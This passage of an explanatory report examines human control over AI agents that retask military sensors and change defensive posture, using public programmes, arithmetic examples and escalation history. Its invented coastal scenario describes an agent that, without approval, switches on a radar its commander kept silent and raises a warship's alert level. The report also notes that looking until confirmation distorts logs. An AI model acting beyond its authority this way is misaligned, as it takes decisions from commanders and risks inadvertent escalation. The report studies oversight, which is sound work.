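# Human control over AI agents that retask military sensors and change defensive posture

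## What the agents do, and what human control over them means

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and tools. Today's agents usually run on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Militaries want them for command and control, the work of directing forces and adjusting their actions as events unfold. Much of that work consists of small decisions about where to point radars, cameras, drones and satellites, and how ready ships, aircraft and air defence batteries should be for an attack. Software that makes such decisions unprompted could change the course of a confrontation before anyone fires a weapon. Governments, engineers and philosophers disagree about what it would take to keep that software under human control.

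### An illustrative sequence

In an invented case on a disputed coast, a radar picks up a faint contact out to sea at night, which could be a small boat, a drone or a patch of rough water. An AI agent with access to the area's sensors reads the radar report and diverts a surveillance drone from watching a shipping lane to take a closer look. Haze spoils the drone's picture. The agent then switches on a second radar, which the local commander had kept silent, and raises a nearby warship's readiness by one level, which sends the crew to their stations. No person approves any of these steps, which appear to the officer on watch as three new lines in a log.

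Sensor tasking means telling a sensor what to observe, and retasking means changing that instruction later, as the agent did with the drone. Cueing means using one sensor's detection to direct another sensor or asset to the same place, as when the radar contact cued the drone. Defensive posture is how ready a force is to defend itself and how it is positioned to do so. It includes the ship's alert level, the force's positions, its active radars and its standing permissions to fire. Switching on the second radar is both sensor tasking and a change in posture, because the radar gathers information and others can detect its transmissions.

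All of this happens early in the kill chain, the sequence of finding a target, identifying and tracking it, attacking it and assessing the result. The chain may well stop there. If the contact turns out to be a fishing boat, nobody attacks it, but the shipping lane has still gone unwatched, the radar has revealed its position and a ship's crew has gone on alert.

A programmer can automate cueing without an agent by writing a rule that points a camera wherever a radar registers a contact. The rule will do the same thing every time. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes a generic design for an agent, which instead relies on a language model to interpret the latest information and select each action. A control loop, the orchestrator, calls the model repeatedly and carries out each action through a tool,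 which may be a sensor, an outside service or another command system. The result becomes input to the next call. A memory holds context, sometimes across changes of watch.

On the coast, the hazy picture was fed back to the model, which chose to try the second radar next. No one had written a rule linking haze to that radar. Richard and colleagues add that variation builds up along such a chain because each step feeds the next, so identical starting inputs can lead to substantially different outcomes. On another night, the same agent might respond to the same faint contact by leaving the ship alone.

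With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. In the coastal case, the agent would have sent the watch officer a request, and the drone would have stayed over its lane until the officer answered. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. The coastal case fits that description only if the officer was watching, understood the log and could still intervene. The intervention window is the time between a supervisor's first chance to notice an action and the moment when stopping it no longer helps. It is fairly long for the drone, which can turn round, and close to zero for the radar, because nobody can recall a transmission. It is therefore safer to apply the two labels to single steps than to whole systems. The same agent might need approval before it changes anything about the ship, but only a watchful supervisor when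 it moves the drone.

### Command, control and the reordering of priorities

Richard and colleagues distinguish command from control, which military usage tends to treat as one thing. Command sets the intent and the initial conditions, and control modifies those conditions as the situation evolves. The commander on the coast had exercised command the evening before. Her intent was to protect the port without provoking the neighbouring navy, and her initial conditions were the drone over the shipping lane, the second radar silent and the ship at ordinary readiness. The agent exercised only control, because it changed all three conditions but not her stated intent.

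Moving the drone did more than gather information. The drone can watch only one place at a time, so sending it to the contact meant ranking the contact above the lane, where the commander had told it to look. Control means modifying a condition that command has set, and this kind of reprioritising does that. It also affects decision rights, which are rights to decide particular matters, held either by order or because the system's tools allow it in practice. Richard and colleagues argue that an agent that picks its own sources acquires such rights, because the choice of source determines what information the commander has to reason with. They note that this often happens without any explicit decision by the organisation. No order had given the coastal agent authority over the second radar, but its working connection to the radar's controls gave it that authority in practice.

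National doctrines distinguish command from control in slightly different ways. According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), Australian doctrine gives a commander responsibility, authority and accountability, and the commander's role is to make decisions and lead. Control is narrower and concerns the execution of orders. The agent's acts still look like control on this account, but the agent made the decisions, which is the commander's role, while responsibility and accountability for them stayed with a commander who was asleep at the time.

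A human subordinate might have done much the same and earned praise for it. Many Western militaries profess mission command, which NATO has adopted as its overarching command philosophy. The commander states the purpose and desired result (the "commander's intent"), sets the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates choose the means. Hepworth and colleagues are sympathetic to extending this latitude to agents but do not think mission command transfers automatically. It rests on a shared understanding of the problem and on mutual trust, which depends on competence in the task. They find that several of its principles hold for machines in some contexts and fail in others. A lieutenant also brings knowledge that the written intent leaves out, such as a sense of which mistakes the commander would find hardest to forgive, whereas an agent has the text, its training, and whatever its designers and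 its memory supply.

Under mission command, commanders still set rules and constraints for their subordinates and monitor progress. For an agent, a constraint can be a control point, a defined place in a process where a person must decide, or can stop or change what happens. An authority threshold is the limit beyond which the agent must ask a named person before acting. The coastal agent had no such threshold. A threshold covering new radar transmissions and changes of alert level would have let it move the drone on its own but required it to wake someone before doing either of the other two.

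### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British disarmament organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate over autonomous weapons in 2013 to describe the control people should keep over individual attacks. A person who sits at a console and directs nothing does not have meaningful control, but what does count is still disputed. The phrase is now applied to much more than individual attacks.

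Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, gave it a more exact content in 2018, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They began with a theory of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had developed for individuals. On that theory, people are responsible for an act if it issues from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven carried the idea over to systems of people and machines and derived two conditions, both of them necessary:

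- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings, however many layers of software lie between the people and the outcome.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and understands that others may rightly hold that person to account for them.

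Neither condition requires a person to approve any step, so an agent may satisfy both without interruption. It may also fail both even if a person signs off on every action.

A practical way to test tracking is to change the reasons and see whether the agent's behaviour changes with them. Suppose that diplomats from the two countries are meeting that week, and the commander wants nothing done that might disturb the talks. An agent that tracks her reasons would still send the drone, perhaps by a wider route, and would leave the second radar off. If it switches the radar on anyway, it has failed at that step, even if it handled the drone correctly. The agent should also respond to changes in the facts. On a rough night, a faint contact is weaker evidence of a boat, so the agent should need stronger evidence before it disturbs a ship's crew.

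The harder problem is deciding what counts as "relevant". The commander wants the contact identified, the ship's captain wants a rested crew, and the foreign ministry wants to avoid an incident. Neither the tracking condition nor an order to protect the port ranks these wishes, so people have to rank them beforehand.

The tracing condition is harder to meet on the coast. The watch officer knows what a radar transmission can set off but may not know how the agent weighs a faint contact against an unwatched shipping lane. An engineer at the supplier may know how the agent selects its tools but nothing about the neighbouring navy. The commander accepted the system into service, perhaps based on a briefing. The condition requires one person who understands both the system's capabilities and its effects, so it fails if each of them understands only part of this. A complete log would not fix the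 problem, because it would show which command went to which radar but not whether anyone could have foreseen it.

The required understanding can also go out of date. An agent with persistent memory may differ from the version that testers examined, and it may gain access to more tools after certification. Richard and colleagues conclude that opacity, adaptation and delegation between agents degrade the operator's mental model of the system. They reasoned from the properties of agents and the assumptions behind test methods, and ran no experiments on operators.

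Hepworth and colleagues, who are military researchers, think meaningful human control is the wrong standard for their profession because it presupposes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They propose "meaningful human command" instead. They also note that the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has moved to another wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Their objection is a good one against equating control with approval of each step, but it is weaker against tracking and tracing, which leave room for a great deal of machine initiative. A person who only commands also leaves all of the control to the agent. On the coast, that would make the radar and the alert acceptable so long as they served the commander's intent, but whether they did is in doubt.

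United States policy instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. "Meaningful" implies a minimum below which control exists in name only, whereas "appropriate" lets human involvement vary with the weapon and the situation, and does not require a human decision at each step. The American phrase also concerns the use of force. Nobody on the coast has used force, so an agent could retask the drone, turn on the radar and put the ship on alert without the phrase applying.

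### What is in use, announced and proposed

The coastal case is invented, and the public record of real systems is more limited and more cautious than the debate might suggest. The Maven Smart System, a data and targeting platform from Palantir, is the most established of these systems. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes it as decision support in use at US combatant command headquarters around the world. In an earlier demonstration by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, a team of 20 used it for targeting work that had required 2,000 people in 2003. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the 2026 war with Iran, said in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

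Agents already operate inside Maven, though the public accounts of them concern logistics. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) describes software that specialists built on the operations floor of US Transportation Command during the Iran war. According to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (2026), which summarises the interview behind that story, the team made about 33 tools in two weeks and used a Palantir product that coordinates and retrains agents. One tool summarised the previous day's aircraft movements and cargo flows in about 15 seconds. About half of the tools remain in use. These figures come from one official, and nobody outside the command has confirmed them.

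Far more agents do office work. Williams reports in *Pentagon staff embracing vibe coding* that Pentagon staff have used simple tools to build more than 100,000 agents, which handle routine administration on unclassified networks. Agents have wider duties in cyber defence. The general in charge of Army Cyber Command said in October 2026 that a human remained in the loop for all of their work there, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

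Agent Network is the project closest to this report's subject. In January, the US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's new name for the Department of Defense, listed it among seven priority projects in a new AI strategy. The project covers agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in the strategy memorandum that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

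Agent Network was launched on 25 June 2026, and by then officials were making more careful claims. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, they describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. They say that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The department promises rigorous testing and oversight throughout development and fielding. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners in the project, which builds on work by Palantir and by Lumbra, a smaller company that makes software for coordinating agents.

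The denial covers selecting and striking targets, so all three of the coastal agent's acts would be compatible with it. Taken literally, the broader assurance that commanders stay in charge of every decision would cover retasking a drone, but officials mention neither sensor tasking nor alert levels. "Scanning" could mean reading data that sensors have already collected, or it could include directing a sensor to collect new data. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, the first uses concern military decision-making and predictive targeting, with humans in supervisory roles. Supervision is closer to a human on the loop than to a commander making every decision, and the public statements do not make clear which the department means.

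Little seems to have emerged about the project since the summer. A promotional article for an August conference, Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network* (2026), repeats the June description. At the time of the launch, an intelligence security official from outside the programme told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*) that keeping track of how every agent in the department performs is a major challenge, and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

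The first half of the coastal sequence exists as a sales proposal. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) describes the AI company Scale's plans for alerting agents that immediately task a better sensor to investigate when a low-quality one picks up an anomaly. It presents the change from humans in the loop to humans on the loop as a central theme of the plan. In a similar illustrative scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent queries ships, aircraft and underwater sensors based on its own view of where the picture has gaps. In their force-readiness scenario, however, the agent proposes changes and the commander decides.

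The closest official text on changing defensive posture is one line about Project Grant in the January memorandum. The project, another of the seven priority projects, is to move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure". The Department of War does not explain in the memorandum what software would do, or whether it could change anything without an order.

In one incident from the Iran war, AI output moved forces by a different route. Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), that a false report that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapons components had set off US military preparations that spring. According to NDTV's *How An AI-Generated Intelligence Report Almost Triggered US-China War* (2026), an analyst had relied on a chatbot that misidentified the cargo. Aircraft were in the air and armed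 personnel were preparing to board when officials rechecked the underlying information and called off the operation. The chatbot itself took no action; people circulated the report and launched the aircraft.

None of these accounts contains evidence of an AI agent changing a force's defensive posture on its own, or describes an agent in service that retasks military sensors without a person's approval. Warships have carried automatic defences such as the Phalanx gun for decades, but these follow fixed rules and are not AI agents. The accounts also cover only what governments and companies have chosen to publish. The Transportation Command official said that many details of the command's other tools are classified, and the same may be true of tools that point sensors.

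## Working out which decisions pass to the agent

Software was choosing where to point sensors long before anyone connected a language model to one. Engineers call this task sensor management. *Optimal Policies Search for Sensor Management* (2009) defines it as the effective use of sensing and data to meet the goals of a mission, and models it as choosing one action at each moment with incomplete information about the situation. Most of the work is arithmetic, but people's judgements enter at particular points, and whoever supplies those judgements is making decisions that a commander may think are hers. A language-model agent also makes decisions that are harder to find because nobody has written them down as numbers.

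### How automated sensor tasking works

The possible actions go well beyond pointing a camera. *Void Probabilities and Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence for Generalized Labeled Multi-Bernoulli Models* (2015), a mathematical paper on tracking many targets at once, lists moving or turning the platform that carries the sensor, changing which sensors are in use, reshaping a radar's beam and altering the signal it transmits. Software chooses among such actions by running a loop:

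1. Estimate what is unknown. The software holds a probability for each thing it cannot observe directly, such as whether a boat is in a given stretch of water.
2. Score each possible observation by how much it should help.
3. Assign sensors to the observations with the best scores, within limits such as fuel and time.
4. Update the estimates with the results, including the times when a sensor found nothing.
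5. Repeat.

How far ahead the software plans depends partly on the sensor. A radar can switch between targets instantly, but a drone has to fly from one to the next. *Information Acquisition with Sensing Robots* (2013) explains that most methods for mobile sensors plan only a short way ahead because of this complication. Such a method may send a drone to a faint contact without accounting for what the drone will miss half an hour later because it is too far away.

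Most of the human judgement is in the scoring step. According to *Sensor Selection Based on Generalized Information Gain for Target Tracking* (2013), common scores include the expected error in a target's estimated position and several measures of how much an observation would reduce uncertainty. *An analysis on metric-driven multi-target sensor management* (2021) says it is not very clear what maximising information means in practice. It favours scores tied to errors that people can measure, such as missed targets and false ones, and says the right measure of performance depends on the task. Somebody therefore has to decide which errors matter and by how much.

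### One drone and two areas

Suppose that one drone can watch either area A or area B. The probability of a threat is 0.10 in A and 0.04 in B. The drone detects 80% of threats in the area it watches, and other sensors detect 20% of threats in the area it leaves. All these figures are invented. If every threat matters equally, the score for each choice is the expected number of threats detected:

- Watch A: (0.10 × 0.80) + (0.04 × 0.20) = 0.088
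- Watch B: (0.10 × 0.20) + (0.04 × 0.80) = 0.052

The software sends the drone to A. Now suppose that B is a ferry route, and that the commander thinks missing a threat there would be five times as bad. The software multiplies each of B's terms by five:

- Watch A: 0.080 + (5 × 0.008) = 0.12
- Watch B: 0.020 + (5 × 0.032) = 0.18

The drone now goes to B, although the probabilities and the drone's abilities have not changed. The choice reverses at a weight of 2.5, so two officers who agreed on every fact but set the weight differently, one at 2 and the other at 3, would send the drone to different places.

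In general, the score for an action is calculated by multiplying three numbers for each area and adding up the results: the probability of a threat, the chance of detecting it if the software takes that action, and the weight given to a miss. Better data can make the first two numbers more accurate but cannot supply the third, which is a human value judgement whoever sets it. A commander might choose the weight deliberately, or a contractor might leave it at one because nobody asked about it. Even if a language model infers the weight from the wording of an order, it is still a judgement about what people ought to protect, and somebody has to answer for it.

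Scoring observations on information alone does not avoid the question. In this example it would favour A, by about 0.37 bits to 0.24, because the calculation leaves out the danger to the ferries. Treating the two areas alike gives the same answer.

If the drone watches A and no sensor finds anything in either area, the update lowers the probability of a threat to about 0.022 in A and 0.032 in B (assuming no false alarms and no movement). B is now more likely to contain a threat, so the drone would go there next even with equal weights. The weight therefore affects how soon and how often each area gets the drone, and a commander who approved the first assignment has not necessarily approved the pattern that follows.

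### A radar shared with a pilot

On 15 December 2020, the US Air Force had a program make a similar trade-off in flight. The program, ARTUµ, controlled the radar of a U-2 spy plane during a simulated missile strike. It used the radar to search for enemy launchers, while the pilot, identified only by the call sign Vudu, needed the same radar to watch for threatening aircraft. As with the two areas, time spent on one search was lost to the other, but here one of the searches protected the pilot.

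The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Takes Control Of A U-2 Spy Plane’s Sensors* (2020) describes ARTUµ as a modified version of µZero, an algorithm that had played chess, Go and video games without prior knowledge of the rules. ARTUµ was not a language-model agent. The U.S. Air Force's *AI Copilot* adds that it had trained on more than half a million simulated runs and that, during the flight, it competed against another computer algorithm in a carefully constructed scenario. The pilot flew the aircraft, and ARTUµ handled the sensor and tactical navigation.

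Will Roper, then head of Air Force acquisition, wrote that ARTUµ made the final decisions on dividing the radar between missile hunting and self-protection, "with no pilot override". The Air Force's own release sounds less absolute, describing the pilot as coordinating with the program on the use of the sensor. Vudu, the pilot, called the program's role "very narrow" and said that he was still, for the most part, the pilot in command. These accounts are consistent if being in command meant flying the aircraft but not controlling the radar.

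The Air Force reported that the pilot and the program shared the sensor successfully and achieved the mission's objectives. It published no detection rates with that claim and no comparison with a pilot working alone. The War Zone could not establish which radar was involved, because U-2s do not usually carry an air-search radar. The flight is good evidence that a military will delegate this kind of choice, at least in a controlled test, but weak evidence that the software chose well.

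The limits on the program are more useful as a precedent. Roper described a software "breaker box" that gave ARTUµ full control of the radar and switched off its access to other subsystems. Operators could change the switches for a different mission. But in using the radar, the program still had to weigh the search for launchers against the pilot's safety. Programs of this type learn from rewards that their designers define, so the laboratory probably set that balance, whether or not anyone there thought of it as a decision about the pilot's safety.

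### Too many targets to approve one by one

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, is attempting something similar across constellations of satellites. DARPA's *Oversight* describes a programme to keep "custody" of up to 1,000 targets, which means knowing where each one is as precisely as the mission requires. Human operators currently manage the most capable satellites, and DARPA says this causes delays and does not scale to so many targets. Under Oversight, the operator would supervise "at an aggregate level".

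If software covering 1,000 targets issued one new instruction per target every ten minutes (an invented rate), it would issue 100 a minute, too many for anyone to consider individually. An operator could still decide which targets mattered most and how long each might go unobserved. The software would decide the rest, including which target to drop when there were too few satellites.

The agent would also have some say over what deserves attention. DARPA's *Oversight Program Aims to Make Space Domain More Tactically Relevant* (2023) explains that new algorithms are meant to detect changes in targets' behaviour and retask satellites accordingly. If a ship leaves its usual route, satellites might observe it more often and spend less time on a ship that keeps to its course. Somebody has to define "usual", and a wrong definition could leave the satellites following harmless ships for days.

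The public evidence for Oversight comes from simulations. Three contractors started work in 2023, when DARPA hoped to have the software on orbiting spacecraft by fiscal year 2026. ASDNews' *BAE to Advance Autonomous Space-Based Surveillance Technology for DARPA* (2025) reported that one of them, BAE Systems, had demonstrated a custody mission on simulated satellites and sensors and won a $16 million contract for the second phase. The announcement does not give the number of targets the software kept in view. The second phase includes larger simulated constellations and plans to install the software on satellites and at ground stations. DARPA had planned a year for this phase, so if it began around the December 2025 announcement, it would finish after fiscal year 2026 ended.

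Researchers still apply reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward, to this problem. *VISTA* (2026) uses it for sensors that track objects in space. Such systems can make choices that surprise their designers, but the designers still have to specify the reward and the possible actions before training starts.

### What a language model adds

A fixed cueing rule leaves nothing to decide during the operation. An optimiser decides where to point a sensor, but it uses a goal and a score that people have already set. A language-model agent also has to work out what the goal means.

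In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, a philosophical paper on agents in warfare, Davidovic (2026) contrasts older command software with language-model agents. The older software can raise an alert when something crosses a perimeter, but only if somebody anticipated that event and programmed the alert. With an agent, a commander could say in the middle of an operation that a hostage might be in one of several trucks, and the agent would work out which sensor data could help find the right one. An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector might set itself sub-goals for surveillance, identifying threats and coordinating interceptions, then reorder them when a new radar track appeared. It could also decide whether the evidence was sufficient, and whether to task another sensor or ask a person.

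Davidovic bases this on how such agents work in general. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far militaries have progressed with them, and finds no public evidence that Lattice, the defence company Anduril's command platform, is built around a language model. Lattice can already recommend sending a drone when incoming data is poor.

Suppose the commander in the two-area example says, "Keep an eye on A, but don't let anything happen in B." The order doesn't specify a weight for either area, so an optimiser cannot use it until somebody supplies one. A language-model agent can act on the order immediately by choosing a priority itself, and may choose a different one the next time it gets the same order. The commander may not realise that the agent has made this difficult decision for her.

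Two recent engineering papers show that this work is at an early stage. *RF-Agent* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for monitoring radio signals with a receiver that can cover only part of the spectrum at a time and take only a limited number of measurements. The user states in ordinary language what counts as confirmation, what to do if a measurement fails and when to stop. A language model interprets these requirements and supervises the search, while separate components handle perception, track the state of the search, count the resources used and write the report. This separation is sensible because a budget is easier to enforce when the model cannot recalculate it than when the model has to keep track of it.

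*Small Language Model enabled Autonomous agent for Language-Conditioned Cognitive Radar* (2026) puts a small, locally run model in charge of a set of radar signal-processing tools. It reports that the model can control them reliably if given a carefully designed prompt, with guidance on choosing algorithms and checks on whether results are physically plausible. The evaluation used synthetic data and a fixed set of tools. The paper leaves adapting the radar's transmissions or sensing policy to future work, along with stricter checks that the instructions sent to the tools match the user's commands. Without those checks, a military system would have a serious weakness, since an agent might interpret an order correctly and still send the radar the wrong instruction.

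Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), the white paper behind the alerting plans that Tadross and Jonker summarise, proposes using agents on a much larger scale. In its scenario, an aircraft carrier and its escorts are in a crowded strait at night. Detection agents monitor raw data for departures from a normal baseline, and an orchestrating agent handles the cueing. The system predicts where a moving target will go and points cameras there in advance. When bandwidth is short, it ranks events by risk, sends more detail about the most serious and summarises or drops data about the rest.

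Each function includes a decision that an officer might otherwise have made about what is normal, which event is the most dangerous or what data nobody will see. Scale AI says its design differs from existing systems, which it calls static and inflexible, because its agents apply judgement, and that this judgement comes from the frameworks and guidance that people build into them. If so, the people who write the guidance share in decisions about the strait, although they may be a supplier's employees who have never met the commander.

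Scale AI also has a commercial interest in the proposal. It is building the system and urging the Pentagon to adopt agents and Congress to fund them. Its claims are best read as a description of what it hopes to sell, as the case study contains no test results. Elsewhere in the white paper, the company concedes that standard measures of AI reliability are still immature.

The white paper is also ambiguous about who decides defensive posture. In one passage, automatic changes to the sensors enable "rapid changes in defense posture and command decisions", which could mean that a commander still sets the posture. In another, the system itself "optimizes defensive postures". The case study mentions adjustable thresholds but does not specify who would adjust them or whether a person would approve a change in readiness.

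### Looking until something confirms

An agent can affect a ship's readiness without controlling it, because the agent gathers the evidence that other people act on. Suppose a standing order tells the crew to go to a higher alert level if a follow-up look confirms a suspicious contact. Each look at a harmless contact has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The officer who wrote the order assumed one follow-up look per contact, and so expected about one in 20 harmless contacts to send the crew to their stations.

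The agent, however, keeps looking until something confirms the contact. The probability that ten independent looks all come back clear is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one false confirmation. The agent has followed the order exactly and made a false alert eight times as likely, without touching the ship's alert system.

It has also changed what "confirmed" means in the log. Suppose a contact has a 4% chance of being a threat, and each look detects a real threat 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the agent confirms the contact on a single look, the probability of a threat rises to 40%. If the agent could take up to ten looks and the log records only that one of them confirmed the contact, the probability is about 9%. An officer who could see that nine clear looks came before the confirmation would have good reason to doubt it.

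Requiring two confirmations out of ten would cut the chance of a false alert to about 1 in 12. That assumes the looks are independent, which they may not be. If a patch of rough water looks like a boat in one camera image, it will probably look like a boat in the same camera's image a minute later, so the second confirmation will add very little. People therefore need to decide how many looks the agent may take, how many must agree and which sensors are different enough to count separately. Zhang and colleagues leave a language model to interpret confirmation and stopping rules of this kind. When a confirmation changes a ship's readiness, these rules determine how easily the crew goes on alert.

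### A picture that depends on the agent

Repeated looks affect one contact at a time, but an agent can also influence what a whole force believes is around it. In the maritime scenario from Richard and colleagues, the agent maintains the common operating picture, a shared display of which vessels and aircraft are where, for a group of ships. It queries whichever source it expects to fill gaps in the picture.

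The agent therefore both identifies the gaps and fills them. If it never treats the northern approach as a gap, it will not query any ships or aircraft there, and that part of the display will stay empty, just as it would if someone had searched the area and found nothing. Judged by its own list of gaps, the agent will still have done well. A record of when a sensor last covered each area, kept outside the agent, would help the officer on watch tell whether an area is empty or has not been observed.

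A related problem arises at the change of watch. Richard and colleagues point out that the agent passes on its inferences along with the observations without distinguishing the two, so the relieving officer could mistake a guess about a ship's course for a radar track. Any list of delegated decisions should therefore include both what the agent observes and how it presents it.

### Listing the delegated decisions

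Orders are a poor starting point for such a list, because they cover only what somebody thought to mention. No order mentioned the coastal agent's link to the second radar, for example. It is better to begin with what the agent can do and then look for the authority. The following procedure is a proposal, not established military practice:

1. List every tool the agent can reach, including any that it can reach through another system or another agent, and every command that each tool accepts. Check the working connections as well as the design documents.
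2. For each command, write down what it would change. Include what would go unobserved, what outsiders could detect and which people would have to respond.
3. Go through the tasking loop and find the judgements in it. Record who set the probabilities and the weights, who decided what counts as confirmation, and who decided when the agent should stop looking, what it should report and when it should ask for help.
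4. For each command and judgement, name the person who authorised it and the order or document that says so. Mark it as authorised, forbidden or never considered.
5. Take every entry that is forbidden or never considered to someone with the authority to decide. That person either grants the permission explicitly or has an engineer remove the agent's access.
6. Run the agent on recorded or simulated events, compare what it does with the list and add whatever is missing. Repeat the exercise whenever the tools, the model or the mission changes.

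In the fifth step, removing access means disabling the connection, as the U-2's breaker box did. If the agent is only instructed not to use the radar, the radar remains available, and a language model decides whether the instruction applies.

The table applies the procedure to the agent on the disputed coast.

| Decision | What allowed it | Authority on record | What someone has to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
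| Move the drone from the shipping lane | Link to the drone | The commander had assigned the drone to the lane; no order ranked the contact above it | How much an unwatched lane matters |
| Take another look after the hazy picture | The language model's interpretation of the result | Never considered | How many looks the agent may take |
| Switch on the second radar | Link to the radar's controls | The commander had kept the radar silent | Whether the agent should have this link at all |
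| Raise the warship's readiness | Link to the ship's alert system | Never considered | What evidence justifies an alert, and who judges it |
| Leave the watch officer out of it | No rule requiring a request | Never considered | Which events the agent must report before it acts |

The last row is easy to miss because the agent sent no command, so searching its logs for radar and drone instructions would not find it. The people compiling the list therefore also have to ask what the agent could have done but did not.

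A single entry in a list of commands can also cover actions with different effects. Richard and colleagues describe an agent that proposes to reassign two army units. One is a maintenance unit moving between support areas. The other is screening the main attack, which would lose that protection an hour before it began. A tester who samples one proposal from each category might examine only the first, because both are reassignments. The authority to move the drone has the same problem. Moving it from an empty lane carries little risk, but moving it an hour before a convoy arrives could leave the convoy unprotected. The list therefore needs separate entries for the two cases, even though the agent would send the drone the same command in both.

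## Judging how an opponent may read an automatic change of posture

A list of delegated decisions should also record how each command would look to an opponent. On the disputed coast, the agent switched on a second radar and raised a warship's readiness because of one faint contact. Officers in the neighbouring navy do not know about the contact. They notice that a silent radar has begun transmitting in the middle of the night, and perhaps that a warship has become busier, and they have to guess why, possibly within minutes.

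It is hard to guess how an opponent will read a change of posture because most of what protects a force from attack also helps it to attack. A crew at its stations is harder to surprise and quicker to fire. An aircraft in the air is safe from a strike on its runway, but it could also be on its way to attack. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, in which one state makes itself safer in ways that make its neighbour feel less safe, and the neighbour responds in kind. If neither meant to provoke the other, analysts call the result inadvertent escalation.

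### What the other side can see

| Step | How an opponent might notice | Two possible readings | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on a radar | Receivers pick up the signal almost at once | Checking a contact, or locating targets | Quick to switch off, but nobody can recall the signal |
| Move a warship | Satellites, patrol aircraft or coastal radar | Leaving an exposed berth, or taking up a firing position | Often takes hours |
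| Launch aircraft | Radar, usually within minutes | Escaping a strike, or starting one | The aircraft can turn back, if the order reaches them |
| Raise an alert level | Indirectly, from radio traffic, crew movements or running engines | Guarding against surprise, or preparing one | Quick to order, slower for an opponent to notice |

The alert level is the hardest of these for an opponent to read. The opponent may miss a change altogether, so that it deters nobody, or may mistake a busy night in port for a higher alert than the one ordered.

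People's existing fears also affect how they interpret the evidence, so an exercise will not reassure observers who expect an attack to begin as one. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* reports that Warsaw Pact forces had long assumed that a NATO offensive could start under cover of an exercise such as Able Archer, which NATO held in November 1983. That autumn, the Soviet Union put its strategic nuclear forces on alert. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), a US review later concluded that the United States might inadvertently have put relations "on a hair trigger".

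Automation makes the evidence even harder to interpret. An opponent who detects a new radar signal will probably assume that an officer chose that moment to transmit. That assumption is wrong if an agent turned the radar on because haze had obscured an image. An opponent who learns that software controls the radars may start to ignore their signals, including one that a commander intends as a warning.

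### The case for a fast response

There are good arguments for changing posture quickly. A missile fired from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine may take much less. In their report to the Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) defended sending bomber crews to their aircraft at the first sign of an attack, because bombers still on the ground when the missiles landed would be lost. Starting the engines did not commit anyone to an attack, which would have required many further decisions. A ship's captain facing a fast anti-ship missile could make a similar argument, with even less time to act.

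Readiness can also prevent an attack, because an attacker who expects the defenders to be ready within minutes gains less from surprise. Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020) at Sandia National Laboratories, writing about space, argue that AI could strengthen deterrence by assessing threats faster and better. Automation may also make a threat more credible. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that a threat gains credibility when those making it limit their own freedom to back down. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over them.

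A predictable response could calm an opponent. If the same radar comes on whenever a vessel crosses a certain line, the neighbouring navy can learn that the signal is routine. This argument applies better to a fixed rule than to a language-model agent, which acts quickly but may respond differently to the same contact from night to night. The agent may therefore lack the predictability that would make its speed safe.

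CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, warns that if combat moved faster than people could follow, they might lose control over escalation and wars could become harder to end. Whether a fast response is worth having therefore depends on how often the alarm is right and how the opponent reacts to a response triggered by a false alarm.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an alarm checks for an attack once a day. It detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1% of quiet days, and a real attack comes once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years. All these figures are invented. Over 10,000 days, the alarm will almost certainly catch the one attack, but it will also sound on about 100 of the 9,999 quiet days. The probability that any given alarm is real is:

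(0.99 × 0.0001) ÷ [(0.99 × 0.0001) + (0.01 × 0.9999)] ≈ 0.0098

When the alarm sounds, it is right about 1% of the time, even though it can truthfully be described as 99% accurate. An agent that raises posture every time it sounds will do so in response to a false alarm about 3.65 times a year.

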